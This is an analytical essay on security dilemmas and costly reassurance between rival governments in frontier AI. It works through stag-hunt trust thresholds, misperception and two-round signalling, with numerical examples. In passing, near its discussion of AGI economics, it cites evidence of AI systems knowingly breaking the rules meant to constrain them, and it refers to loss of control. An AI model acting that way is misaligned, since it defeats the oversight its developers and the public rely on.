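# Uncertainty about rivals' intentions and costly reassurance in AI competition

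## Why two cautious rivals can still race

A security dilemma exists when the measures one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. Scholars have used the idea since the early 1950s to explain arms races and wars between governments that would have preferred to avoid them. It also applies to competition over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

Suppose two governments lead in AI. Both fear that an advanced system could cause a catastrophe, either because its developers lose control of it or because someone misuses it, and both would rather slow down together than race. But neither can observe the other's intentions, and each suspects that the other would use a slowdown to pull ahead. So each continues at full speed as a precaution, and each takes the other's speed as support for its suspicion. They end up in a race that neither wanted, even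 if neither is aggressive or foolish. Reassurance is action that a state takes to break this pattern by raising its rival's trust.

### The stag hunt

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the problem its standard form in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He starts from the fact that no authority above states can enforce a bargain between them. A policy that serves a state well if others cooperate may therefore bring disaster if they do not.

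Jervis borrows an example from Rousseau. A party of hunters can trap a stag if every man holds his position, and then they all eat well. If one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, which he likes less than stag, the others get nothing. Every hunter ranks the outcomes in the same order, from best to worst: catching the stag together, chasing a rabbit while the others stay at their posts, everyone chasing rabbits, and staying at his post while someone else leaves. When Jervis applies this to states, mutual disarmament is the best outcome, an arms race is the second worst, and disarming alone is the worst.

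Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both players do best by cooperating, but each is safer defecting if the other might defect. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each player's favourite outcome is to cheat a partner who cooperates. As Jervis points out, such a player has offensive as well as defensive reasons to defect, and if the game takes place only once, defection is the only rational choice. The difference matters for policy because better information about a rival can make cooperation possible in a stag hunt, where fear is the only obstacle, whereas cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma requires a change in the incentives.

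In a stag hunt, a hunter can doubt the others even when they all want the stag. Jervis suggests that another hunter might not understand the situation, might not control himself when he sees a rabbit, or might think some other member of the party unreliable. Voicing the doubt makes things worse, because the others then think the hunter who voiced it is more likely to abandon the hunt.

Governments can also enter a race because they fail to consider the option that neither side races. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on a proposed railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the cases in which Britain alone, Russia alone or both built a line, and favoured building, but he never mentioned the case in which neither built one. An official who compares only the cases in which one or both sides race to develop AI will also favour racing.

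Real rivals also do not know which game the other side is playing. A state's type is what it privately wants. A security-seeking state has the stag hunter's ranking and prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperative rival. An expansionist state, which scholars often call "greedy", has the prisoner's dilemma ranking and prefers the exploitation. Trust is the probability a state assigns to its rival being security-seeking.

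Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse a game of this kind, in which each player may be "normal" or may be a "bad" type that always acts hawkishly. If either player thinks the other is likely enough to be bad, both act hawkishly in the only equilibrium, even if both are normal. Distrust on one side is enough, because a trusting government that knows its rival distrusts it will expect the rival to act hawkishly and will do the same. The trust threshold, the lowest level of trust at which a security-seeking state will cooperate, depends on the payoffs.

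Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish this mistrust from two other failures of information. Misperception is imperfect observation of what the adversary did. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the adversary saw, or about how much it now trusts. Their example of misunderstanding is the visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, which most Americans thought consistent with the status quo but China saw as a significant escalation. A reassuring gesture on AI can fail in the same way if the sender believes it has made a concession but the receiver hasn't noticed one.

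### What it would mean to cooperate on frontier AI

Hunters either stay or leave. For AI, "cooperate" needs a concrete meaning before anyone can tell whether a state is doing it.

Restraint could mean keeping a training run, the computation (often lasting months) that produces a model, below an agreed size. A state could defect by doing a larger run, perhaps in secret, and the state that kept to the limit might then face a better model than its own. Restraint could also mean delaying the release of a finished model until testers have examined it. A state could defect openly by releasing the model early, or secretly by letting its military or intelligence services use it while the public waits. Or restraint could mean keeping AI systems out of military command, above all out of decisions to launch weapons. A state that does this alone may give up some speed, but it also avoids accidents its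 own AI systems might cause, so its restraint may be worth something even if the rival does not follow.

Jervis argues that when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, states that want only security can recognise each other, get early warning of aggression, and agree to ban offensive weapons. Charles Glaser describes the opposite case in GW Research (2011), a George Washington University magazine. He says that China and the United States could end up in armed conflict even if both wanted only enough security to defend themselves, and that the security dilemma is particularly severe when a state preparing to defend itself appears to act just like one preparing to attack.

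General-purpose AI is close to that severe case. A model that finds software flaws can help repair or exploit them, and a very large training run looks much the same whatever its owner intends. A ban on a particular use, such as launching nuclear weapons, is easier to classify as defensive or offensive, but compliance with it is probably harder to observe than a large data centre. A state that wants to reassure a rival will often have to choose between moves that reveal more about its intentions and moves that the rival can observe more easily.

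A state's decision to race depends as much on what it stands to lose as on what it believes about its rival. A hunter who will starve if he does not eat today may go after the rabbit even if he greatly trusts his companions. Jervis finds the same reasoning in the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Advocates replied that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps could have agreed entirely about Soviet intentions and still disagreed about the programme. People who expect a lead in AI to be decisive are in the same position as the advocates, and it would take a great deal of trust in a rival to persuade them to hold back.

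### Can a state know what its rival wants?

A government that wants to be trusted can say that it seeks only security, but an expansionist government could say the same just as easily, so such statements are cheap talk. A costly signal is an action that gives evidence of a state's intentions because an expansionist state would find it less worthwhile than a security-seeking state would. Scholars have long disputed whether such signals exist between great powers.

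Offensive realists think that reassurance does not work, or at least that no great power can safely rely on it. John Mearsheimer (2010), in *The Gathering Storm*, a lecture on China's rise, argues that states can count each other's weapons but cannot verify intentions, which exist only in the minds of leaders. Leaders lie to foreign audiences. Military posture reveals little about intentions, since the forces a state builds to defend itself can usually also be used to attack; negotiators at the disarmament conference of 1932 failed to agree on whether tanks and aircraft carriers were offensive or defensive. Past conduct is a poor guide because leaders and circumstances change. A weak state's good behaviour is especially uninformative. China in 2010 was too weak to confront the United States, so its restraint could not show how it would act once it was strong enough.

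Mearsheimer applies the same reasoning to China's view of the United States, which had powerful forces in the region and had been at war for 14 of the 21 years since the Cold War ended. He does not claim that either country is necessarily aggressive, only that neither can rule it out in the other. He argues that no higher authority will rescue a state that guesses wrong, so the best protection is to be much more powerful than everyone else.

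In the interview *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), Mearsheimer said that anyone who showed that states can communicate their intentions would deal his theory "a mortal blow". His interviewers suggested the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev as a counterexample, because he had cut back forces suited to surprise attack in order to reassure the West. Mearsheimer answered that the Soviet Union was collapsing, and that its capability had changed rather than anyone's knowledge of its intentions. He conceded that building only defensive weapons would, in theory, signal benign intentions, but he doubted that anyone could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones in practice.

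Sebastian Rosato's *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014) extends the argument to every kind of evidence that scholars have proposed. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, an International Security policy brief based on the article, gives his reasons. He contends that democracies are no more peaceful than other states and that shared ideology has not prevented wars. Great powers rarely make deep arms cuts, because these would leave them vulnerable, and international institutions cannot force powerful members to obey. A state planning aggression may also act peacefully to lull its victims, while a peaceful state may act tough to deter predators. In a later book, Rosato argues that the Soviet Union and the United States continued to mistrust each other even at the end of the Cold War.

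Jervis accepts several of these premises, including that no simple definition separates offensive from defensive weapons and that no government can bind its successors. But he sides with the British Foreign Secretary Sir John Simon, who told sceptics in the 1930s that practical people could still see that some things lay well to one side of the line, even if nobody could draw it exactly. Fortifications cannot occupy a neighbour's territory, so a state that relied almost entirely on them would pose little threat. Jervis adds two measures that do not require knowing a rival's intentions. Inspection relieves immediate worries and gives warning of future danger. Splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones lets each side see whether the other has kept its word, and limits the harm if it has not.

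Glaser, in *Rational Theory of International Politics*, treats what a state knows about its adversary's motives as something that varies from case to case and affects which strategy makes sense. Uncertainty in his account is a matter of degree. Kydd (2007), in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, maintains that even states with strong mutual mistrust can reassure each other and cooperate, provided they are trustworthy. The proviso is serious. Andrew Kydd thinks that the West was mostly right to distrust Moscow during the Cold War, since the Soviet Union did not deserve trust. Both men were among the scholars who replied to Rosato in the journal International Security, in Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015), *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*

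The two camps agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Both accept that words don't settle a rival's intentions and that today's evidence doesn't guarantee how future leaders will act. Mearsheimer shows convincingly that certainty is out of reach, but a stag hunter needs only enough confidence to clear his threshold for cooperating. Uncertainty makes competition necessary only if a mistake would be so ruinous that even a small chance of it outweighs everything cooperation could bring. That may be true of some AI capabilities and false of others, so it has to be argued case by case. Rosato's objection is harder to meet because he holds that the available evidence should not change confidence much. The best answer to him is to point to a specific action that an expansionist state would have been unlikely to take.

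How often two cautious states race each other is also unresolved. Acemoglu and Wolitzky report Kydd's result, from a model with a single round of play, that such spirals are probably a small share of observed conflicts. They find that this need not hold when the players interact repeatedly, because one misread action can start a long period of hostility. A rival that races may therefore be either hostile or cautious, and an appraiser should not assume either.

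### Three doubts about a rival

"Can we trust them?" runs together several questions about AI, and evidence that answers one of them may be worthless for another.

One uncertainty is whether the rival wants dominance. Realists and their critics argue about this question, and in China's case it is far from settled. *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026) includes an objection to scholars who read Beijing's statements as proof of steady intentions: even if China's goals have not changed, its tolerance for risk has risen as its capabilities have grown. A state's choices are useful evidence of its intentions if an expansionist state would have to give up something it values to make them, and if the state had the power to choose otherwise. A state that is behind in AI reveals little by proposing a mutual pause, since a pause would suit it whether or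 not it wants dominance.

A rival may also be content with its place in the world but not believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Like the hunter who does not understand the situation, it has no designs on anyone but sees little point in slowing down. One way to tell whether a rival sincerely fears AI is to look for precautions that it takes at its own expense and would want even if no other country were watching. These precautions do not show that it has given up on dominance. Rosato observes that a state seeking security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals, and a government terrified of AI might decide that nobody else should have it. In the terms used here, such a government is expansionist even if its fear is sincere, because it would rather exploit a rival's restraint than match it.

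The remaining doubt is whether the rival can make its own firms comply. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI and that their incentives may diverge from those of their home state. A president can want peace and fear AI, yet be unable to stop a laboratory from starting a forbidden training run. Other states can judge a government's control over its firms from its legal powers, inspectors and record of enforcement, but not from speeches or summit gestures. Doubt about that control also makes violations harder to interpret. Acemoglu and Wolitzky imagine a low-ranking Athenian commander who acts more aggressively than his leaders wished, so that Sparta misjudges Athens. A company that breaks a limit its government meant to keep could mislead a rival in the same way.

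### The order of an appraisal

Anyone judging or designing a reassuring gesture should first decide which of these doubts it is meant to reduce. They should then consider the stakes, which determine how much trust cooperation requires. If it requires a lot, a gesture that raises trust from very low to low will change nothing. Finally, they should ask how much more likely a security-seeking state is to make the gesture than an expansionist one, and what kind of cost the sender has taken on.

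Those questions apply in turn to unilateral restraint, openness about training runs, shared safety evaluations and incident warnings, and domestic regulation. In each case, the appraiser has to account for the private firms that build the systems and the possibility that officials on the other side will read the gesture differently than they should in theory. It is worth judging what Washington and Beijing have tried since 2023, including their current dialogue, only after that appraisal.

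## Working out how much trust cooperation requires

A simple game shows how much trust a security-seeking state needs before it should cooperate. Two states, A and B, each choose to cooperate (for example, by keeping a training run below an agreed size) or defect, without first seeing what the other does. Each knows its own type but can only assign a probability to the other's.

The table gives the payoff to the state choosing the row, on a scale where mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection is worth 0.

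| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **State cooperates** | 1 | −k |
| **State defects** | e | 0 |

The state's exposure, k, is what it loses if it cooperates and its rival does not. The number e is what it gets by exploiting a cooperative rival. By definition, e is above 1 for an expansionist state and below 1 for a security-seeking one. Acemoglu and Wolitzky use the same payoffs in their basic model, but call k the "second-strike disadvantage" and e the "first-strike advantage".

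### Deriving the threshold

Suppose A is security-seeking and expects B to cooperate if B is security-seeking too. A's trust, p, is then also the probability that B will cooperate. If A cooperates, it gets 1 with probability p and −k with probability 1 − p. If A defects, it gets e with probability p and otherwise nothing. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

p − (1 − p)k ≥ pe

Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + k − e) ≥ k, and therefore

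p ≥ k / (1 + k − e)

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. With k = 1 and e = 0.5, it is 2/3. If A is more afraid of falling behind in AI, so that k = 3, the threshold rises to about 0.86. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real government's payoffs.

The formula compares the losses from two possible mistakes. If A trusts an expansionist rival, it loses k. If it distrusts a security-seeking one, it loses 1 − e, the difference in payoff between cooperating with that rival and exploiting it. With k = 3 and e = 0.5, the first loss is six times the second, so A needs odds of at least six to one that B is security-seeking to cooperate.

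Enough trust makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. Yoder and Haynes note in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020) that mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of trust, because a state that expects its rival to defect should defect as well. Kydd sets this outcome aside as unrealistic for states that trust each other enough to do better. He may be too optimistic about governments with a long habit of competing. In the laboratory, Yoder and Haynes's subjects also cooperated less often than Kydd's model predicts. Talk is useful here in a way it isn't elsewhere, because even a statement that reveals nothing about a state's type can help two sufficiently trusting states settle on the same choice.

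### Two routes to collapse

Cooperation can fail, most obviously, because A doubts B. Suppose k = 1 and e = 0.5, which makes the threshold 2/3, and suppose A's trust is only 0.5. Cooperating is then worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to A on average, and defecting is worth 0.25, so A defects.

Cooperation can also fail when A trusts B but expects B to doubt A. Suppose A's trust in B is 0.9, B's trust in A is 0.6, and each knows the other's figure. If A considered only its own trust in B, it would cooperate, since its expected payoff would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, against 0.45 for defecting. But B's trust is below 2/3, so B will defect even if it is security-seeking, because its expected payoff is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 from cooperating and 0.3 from defecting. A can work this out, so it defects too, since its payoff would be −1 if it cooperated and 0 if it defected.

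A could help by giving B a reason to raise its trust in A from 0.6 to at least 2/3. More evidence that B is security-seeking would not help, because A would defect even if it were certain of this. The obstacle is B's doubt about A. A government that already trusts its rival may therefore be the one that most needs to send reassurance. Officials can easily miss this if they treat every failure to cooperate as a problem with the other side's credibility.

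In practice A will not know exactly how much B trusts it. Suppose A thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a security-seeking B trusts it enough to cooperate. The chance that B cooperates is then 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which is just too low for A to cooperate. The two states may also have different thresholds. If B is behind in AI and fears that falling further behind would be permanent, B's k may be 3 when A's is 1, and A would have to raise B's trust to 0.86.

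### Misread moves and lasting mistrust

The game so far has a single round, and neither state misreads the other's move. Acemoglu and Wolitzky relax both assumptions. They first let one state move before the other. The second state mistakes a cooperative move for a hostile one with probability m, but it always recognises a hostile move.

Suppose A moves first and B answers in kind. If A defects, B defects too, and A gets 0. If A cooperates, it gets 1 only if B is security-seeking and reads the move correctly, which has probability p(1 − m), and −k otherwise. A should cooperate if

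p ≥ k / ((1 + k)(1 − m))

With k = 1 and m = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.56, lower than the 2/3 in the simultaneous game. The temptation e no longer affects the threshold, because A can't exploit a rival that sees its move before replying. Taking turns makes cooperation easier as long as misreadings are rare enough. With k = 1 and e = 0.5, the advantage disappears once m reaches 0.25. The advantage also depends on B seeing A's move before committing itself. If either state can change course before the other notices, the simultaneous game applies again.

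A single misreading can lead a state to defect. Suppose both states begin with trust of 0.8, and m is 0.1. If B sees what looks like a hostile move, either A is security-seeking and B misread the move (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), or A is expansionist (0.2). B's trust falls to 0.08/0.28, or about 0.29, and B defects.

The outcome depends on whether A knows that B misread it. In a repeated version of the game, the two states take turns moving first. If misreadings are public, A knows that B's hostile reply came from a mistake, so it still trusts B and cooperates again on its next turn. Sooner or later, B reads A correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two security-seeking states in this position eventually settle into cooperation with probability 1.

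If misreadings are private, A sees only that B appears to have turned hostile. A can't tell whether B is expansionist, B misread A's earlier move, or A is misreading B now. With the same numbers, A's trust falls from 0.8 to about 0.43, below the 0.56 it needs to move first. So A defects, which seems to B to confirm its suspicion, and the two remain in conflict in every later round, although both are security-seeking. Mistrust also persists if trust starts below the threshold for moving first, because neither state ever makes the move from which the other could learn.

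In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's third version, the states have short memories. Each generation of leaders knows how the rival behaved last time but not how the quarrel began. After enough rounds, conflict is weak evidence of either side's intentions, since any early accident could have caused it. A security-seeking state therefore tries cooperation again. With the numbers above, it would do so every fourth round. If misreadings became ten times rarer, it would wait thirty rounds, because a hostile-looking move would be stronger evidence of bad intent. So clearer observation makes conflicts begin less often but last longer, and total conflict may hardly change unless initial mistrust also falls.

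These results come from simple models in which states care only about the current round, their types never change, and an expansionist state never cooperates, even as a trick. The last assumption matters most because it makes one correctly read cooperative move proof of good intentions. Models of two-stage signalling drop it. The difference between public and private misreadings probably still matters without these simplifications, and it implies that a government that makes a conciliatory move on AI should find out how its rival understood it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that international organisations may have helped to keep peace partly by letting states recognise each other's misperceptions, though they expect it would be difficult to remove every misunderstanding.

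### Estimating the numbers for AI

An appraiser should estimate k and e for a specific proposal, because the exposure from delaying a model's release for three weeks is largely unrelated to the exposure from a cap on training runs. The appraiser describes how the state would fare if both sides kept to the proposal, if neither did, and if only one did.

In these terms, k is the extra harm of holding back alone, compared with racing alongside the rival, divided by the gain from replacing a race with mutual restraint. Beliefs about the danger of AI therefore affect k as much as beliefs about the rival do. Someone who thinks a race would probably end in disaster for everyone sees a large gain from mutual restraint and little extra harm in holding back alone, so k is small. Someone who thinks advanced AI is fairly safe sees almost no gain from mutual restraint, so k is very large, and if there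 is no gain, there is no reason to cooperate. Convincing a complacent rival that the danger is real may do more for cooperation than convincing it of one's own good intentions.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an American race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. It models such a race as a stag hunt, which it calls a "trust dilemma", and argues that cooperation requires less trust as mutual restraint becomes more valuable relative to a race. In its illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 from mutual restraint and 1 from a race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0. (The paper's printed table swaps the last two payoffs, which contradicts its argument.) On the scale used here, k and e are both 1/9, so the threshold is only 0.11.

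The same paper also describes a scenario in which the United States is about to build superintelligence. Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and, if it holds back, a 20 per cent chance that China will build one. It considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control. A state that cares only about survival will build the system, because that carries the lower risk. In the game, these figures give k = 9, e = 0 and a threshold of 0.9. The 80 per cent chance of Chinese restraint falls below that threshold.

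The thresholds of 0.11 and 0.9 differ because under the first set of payoffs a race is nearly as bad as being left behind in one, whereas under the second Washington expects to win and probably survive. For a state in the second case, the threshold is 1 minus the chance that its own system ends in catastrophe, so a 10 per cent chance gives 0.9 and a 50 per cent chance would give 0.5. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that far from perfect verification could still support cooperation. That holds for governments that share the paper's view of the danger, but not for the government in its own example.

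*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a much bleaker result by measuring a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. On this measure, a state that pauses alone always loses security, so each state does best by racing whatever the other does. In the terms used here, e is above 1 for every state, so no amount of trust is enough and reassurance is useless. But the measure leaves out the harm an uncontrolled system could do. The paper justifies this on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, is a prospective one. Some governments may well think this way, but the argument is a weak basis for saying that all of them must, particularly since there is already evidence of AI systems knowingly breaking the rules meant to constrain them (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum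 and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

The hardest input to estimate is probably the harm of being left behind, because nobody knows whether a lead in AI would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues describe the disagreement among analysts. Some fear that a very advanced system could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence impenetrable, and so neutralise the rival's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such efforts, and others expect espionage to erase any lead. An official who agrees with Fearon might put k near 1 for a cap on training runs, while one who fears losing the deterrent might put it at 10. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. The two governments may therefore disagree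 about which of them is ahead, and so about which has more to lose.

A rival's e is nearly as hard to estimate. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a state's type is whether it would violate its rival's sovereignty once it held a decisive advantage. No state has held such an advantage through AI, so there is no record of how one behaves, and a government may not know even what it would do itself. Intelligence agencies can at least collect evidence on how much the rival distrusts their own country, although officials tend to be less interested in that than in whether the rival can be trusted.

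With inputs this uncertain, a range is more honest than a single figure. The next table gives the threshold for several combinations.

| Exposure | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| k = 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| k = 10 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Suppose analysts estimate trust in the rival at between 0.4 and 0.6. A proposal with k of 3 or more fails in every column, so there is no point in arguing further about e. A proposal with k of 0.25 passes unless exploitation is nearly as attractive as mutual cooperation. At k = 1 and e = 0, the threshold lies inside the analysts' range, so better evidence about the rival could change the decision.

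The table also suggests how to redesign a proposal that fails. A shorter commitment, or one that a state can reverse quickly once it detects cheating, has a smaller k. Some restraint may need no trust. If keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions is worthwhile even when the rival does not follow, then k is zero or negative, and a security-seeking state should do it even if it distrusts the rival.

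### What a rival's racing proves

A frightened security-seeking state would race to develop AI, but officials who see a rival racing often conclude that it wants dominance. In the case where A's trust was 0.9 and B's was 0.6, both raced, and both may have been security-seeking. If B treats A's racing as proof of expansionism, B's trust falls from 0.6 to zero, even though A raced only in response to B's doubts.

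How much B should learn from seeing A race depends on how likely a security-seeking A would have been to race in the same circumstances. If it would certainly have raced, B learns nothing and its trust should stay at 0.6. If there was an even chance, B's trust should fall to about 0.43, and if the chance was only one in ten, to about 0.13. B has to choose among these figures by estimating A's payoffs and how A sees B, not by studying A's data centres.

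Both sides in the current rivalry could make this mistake. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" An analyst in Beijing could read both as a plan for dominance, but a government that feared Chinese dominance and only wanted to prevent it could have made the same recommendation and perhaps used the same slogan. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they warn that the United States could provoke a race that has not fully begun. If China then sped up, Americans who took this as confirmation that it sought dominance would be overlooking their own part in it.

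Racing is better evidence of expansionism when fear is a poor explanation for it. Fear would be a poor explanation if the rival kept racing after receiving strong reassurance and showing that it understood the reassurance, or if it rejected an arrangement under which it had little to lose.

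## Testing whether a gesture reveals intentions

A conciliatory move can mislead a rival as easily as racing can. An expansionist state that expects to profit from being trusted has good reason to behave well for a while, so the receiver must judge whether such a state would have avoided the move. According to *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000), trustworthy players can reassure each other with moves that untrustworthy players would avoid if they are more willing than untrustworthy players to take risks to attain mutual cooperation. This condition concerns risk rather than expense, and some very expensive gestures fail it.

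### Why expense alone does not reassure

Suppose a government demolishes a new data centre purely to prove that it is sincere. Economists call this burning money. The loss is the same whatever the government wants, and it will accept the loss if it values being trusted more. On the scale used so far, a security-seeking state that wins the trust of a security-seeking rival gets mutual cooperation, worth 1. An expansionist state with e = 1.5 that wins the same trust can exploit the rival, which is worth 1.5.

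A loss of 0.8 deters neither state, and a loss of 1.6 deters both. A loss of 1.2 deters only the security-seeking state, so a receiver who saw a rival burn that much should trust it less than before. No loss that falls equally on both types deters only the expansionist. Burning money could work if trust were worth more to the security-seeking state, perhaps because it feared a race far more than the expansionist did, but a receiver would need independent reasons to believe that.

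Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal has to be costly to a dishonest sender but need not cost an honest one anything. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom reach a similar conclusion about animals in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*. They construct cases in which signals stay honest at no cost even though the interests of sender and receiver conflict, and they suggest that researchers measure what a sender would lose by deviating from honest behaviour, not what it gives up when it behaves honestly. An official assessing a gesture therefore needs to estimate how much worse off an expansionist state would be for having made it, rather than what the gesture cost the state that made it.

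### How large a first step should be

Kydd's reassurance game makes faking costly by dividing cooperation into two rounds. Both states choose at the same time whether to cooperate, see what the other did, revise their trust and choose again. The size of the first round relative to the second can vary, and Kydd's main result depends on setting it correctly.

Using the payoffs from the previous section, let k = 1, and let e be 0.5 for a security-seeking state and 1.5 for an expansionist one. The states put a share s of the total stakes at risk in the first round and leave 1 − s for the second. The first round separates the two types if security-seeking states cooperate in it and expansionist states defect. Each state then knows its rival's type. In the second round, two security-seeking states cooperate, and a state that defected in the first can expect its rival to defect.

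Take a security-seeking state whose trust in its rival is p. If it cooperates at once, it gains s from a security-seeking rival and loses s to an expansionist one. In the second round it gains 1 − s from the security-seeking rival and loses nothing to the expansionist, because it now knows to defect. Its expected total is

sp − s(1 − p) + (1 − s)p = p − s(1 − p)

If it defects at once, it gets 0.5s from a security-seeking rival and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is at least as good when

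p − s(1 − p) ≥ 0.5sp, or s ≤ p / (1 − 0.5p)

An expansionist state that defects at once gets 1.5s from a security-seeking rival and nothing afterwards. If it imitates a security-seeking state instead, it has the same first round as the honest cooperator, and then it exploits the rival it has deceived. It prefers to show its hand when

1.5sp ≥ sp − s(1 − p) + 1.5(1 − s)p, or s ≥ 1.5p / (1 + p)

At trust of 0.45, the step size s must therefore lie between about 0.47 and 0.58. With a step of 0.3, an expansionist imitates because it gets about 0.44 by imitating and 0.20 by defecting. With a step of 0.7, a security-seeking state won't risk cooperating because it gets about 0.07 by cooperating and 0.16 by defecting. With a step of 0.5, the expansionist does better by defecting (0.34 against 0.29) and the security-seeking state does better by cooperating (0.18 against 0.11).

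These two states could not have cooperated in a single round, since 0.45 is below the trust threshold of 2/3. They can cooperate in two rounds because an expansionist rival can take only half as much from them before they learn that it is expansionist. But half the stakes is a lot to risk in the first round, and much of what diplomats call confidence-building would risk far less.

The range of workable steps depends on initial trust.

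| Initial trust | Smallest step that deters imitation | Largest step a security-seeking state will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

As trust falls, a security-seeking state expects to lose its opening stake more often, so it will risk less. The smallest step that deters imitation also shrinks, but more slowly. The two limits meet where 1.5/(1 + p) equals 1/(1 − 0.5p), which gives p = 2/7, or about 0.29, and a step of one third. Below that level of trust, no step can reveal intentions, because any step small enough for a security-seeking state to risk is also small enough for an expansionist to fake.

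### When trust is too low to begin

This minimum appears to contradict Kydd, whom Yoder and Haynes quote as saying that security-seeking states can find suitable costly signals "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". The disagreement comes from the payoffs. In Yoder and Haynes's version of the game, mutual cooperation is worth 2 to a security-seeking state, exploiting its rival is worth 2 to an expansionist, and either loses 1 if its rival exploits it. Winning trust is therefore worth the same to both. But an expansionist that cooperates in the first round also gives up a chance to exploit its rival, so it is always less willing to cooperate, and some signal will distinguish the two however low trust is.

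In the example above, winning trust is worth 1.5 to the expansionist and 1 to the security-seeking state. When trust is very low, both expect to lose nearly all of their opening stake, and the expansionist will stake more because it has more to win. Kydd's condition therefore fails.

The right payoffs for AI depend on what a state could do with a lead. If a lead would bring lasting dominance, exploitation is worth more and the minimum rises, to about 0.36 if e for the expansionist is 3 instead of 1.5. If rivals would soon catch up, the minimum is lower. Kydd's optimism is therefore hardest to justify for the capabilities that governments fear most.

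A designer can lower the minimum by reducing exposure or by dividing up what follows the opening move. Reducing exposure, k, from 1 to 0.5 lowers the minimum from 0.29 to about 0.17. To see the effect of division, suppose the states split the second round into two equal steps and each can see whether the other has cheated before taking the next. An expansionist that has passed the opening test now does best by behaving well in the first of these steps and cheating in the second. It gets an average of 1.25 per unit of the remaining stakes instead of 1.5, and the minimum falls to about 0.18. This gives a second justification for Jervis's advice to split a large bargain into small ones, because the division limits what a pretender can win as well as what an honest state can lose. The opening step still has to be substantial. At trust of 0.2, it would have to be about 22 per cent of the total,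 with almost no room for error.

People seem to need more trust than the game implies. Yoder and Haynes had 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates, play a version of it for money. When each player had a one-in-three chance of being security-seeking and the first round was of intermediate size, pairs of security-seeking players still ended in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time. The theory predicts that at least one of those intermediate sizes would avoid conflict nearly every time. The participants were mostly students playing for a dollar, not government officials, but it is hard to see why officials with far more to lose would be bolder.

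All of this assumes that cooperation can reveal a rival's aims but can't change them. *Endogenous preferences, credible signaling, and the security dilemma* (2025) drops that assumption. In its model, a security-seeking state may start cooperating when it would otherwise consider that too risky, and may even continue after a hostile reply, because its conduct might make the rival more cooperative. This possibility also creates new ways for states that both want peace to end up in conflict. The hope of changing a rival is not enough to justify a bad risk, and a government acting on that hope needs some evidence that the change is happening.

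### Weighing a move after a rival makes it

A sender can choose the size of its step. The receiver has to take the move as it comes and decide how far to revise its trust. Bayes' rule gives the answer most simply in odds, where trust of p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p) that the rival is security-seeking:

odds after the move = odds before the move × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a security-seeking state is to make the move than an expansionist one. Suppose trust is 0.2, or odds of 1 to 4. To reach the threshold of 2/3, or odds of 2 to 1, the receiver needs a likelihood ratio of 8. Starting from 0.4 it would need only 3, and from 0.1 it would need 18. If greater exposure raised the threshold to about 0.86, a receiver starting at 0.2 would need a ratio of 24.

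A move that no expansionist would make has an infinite likelihood ratio, so observing it once proves that a state is security-seeking. Real moves have finite ratios because some expansionists imitate security-seeking states. If a security-seeking state would certainly make the move and an expansionist would make it half the time, the ratio is 2, and trust rises from 0.2 to only 0.33. For a ratio of 8, an expansionist must make the move no more than one time in eight.

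When the first step in the two-round game is too small, expansionist states can be expected to imitate security-seeking ones some of the time. If every expansionist imitated, a cooperative move would leave trust unchanged and imitators would gain nothing. If none did, the receiver would believe every cooperative move and an imitator would gain a lot. Security-seeking states that see a cooperative first move, in turn, respond with cooperation only some of the time. With initial trust of 0.45, an imitation rate above about 41 per cent would leave trust below 2/3 even after a cooperative move.

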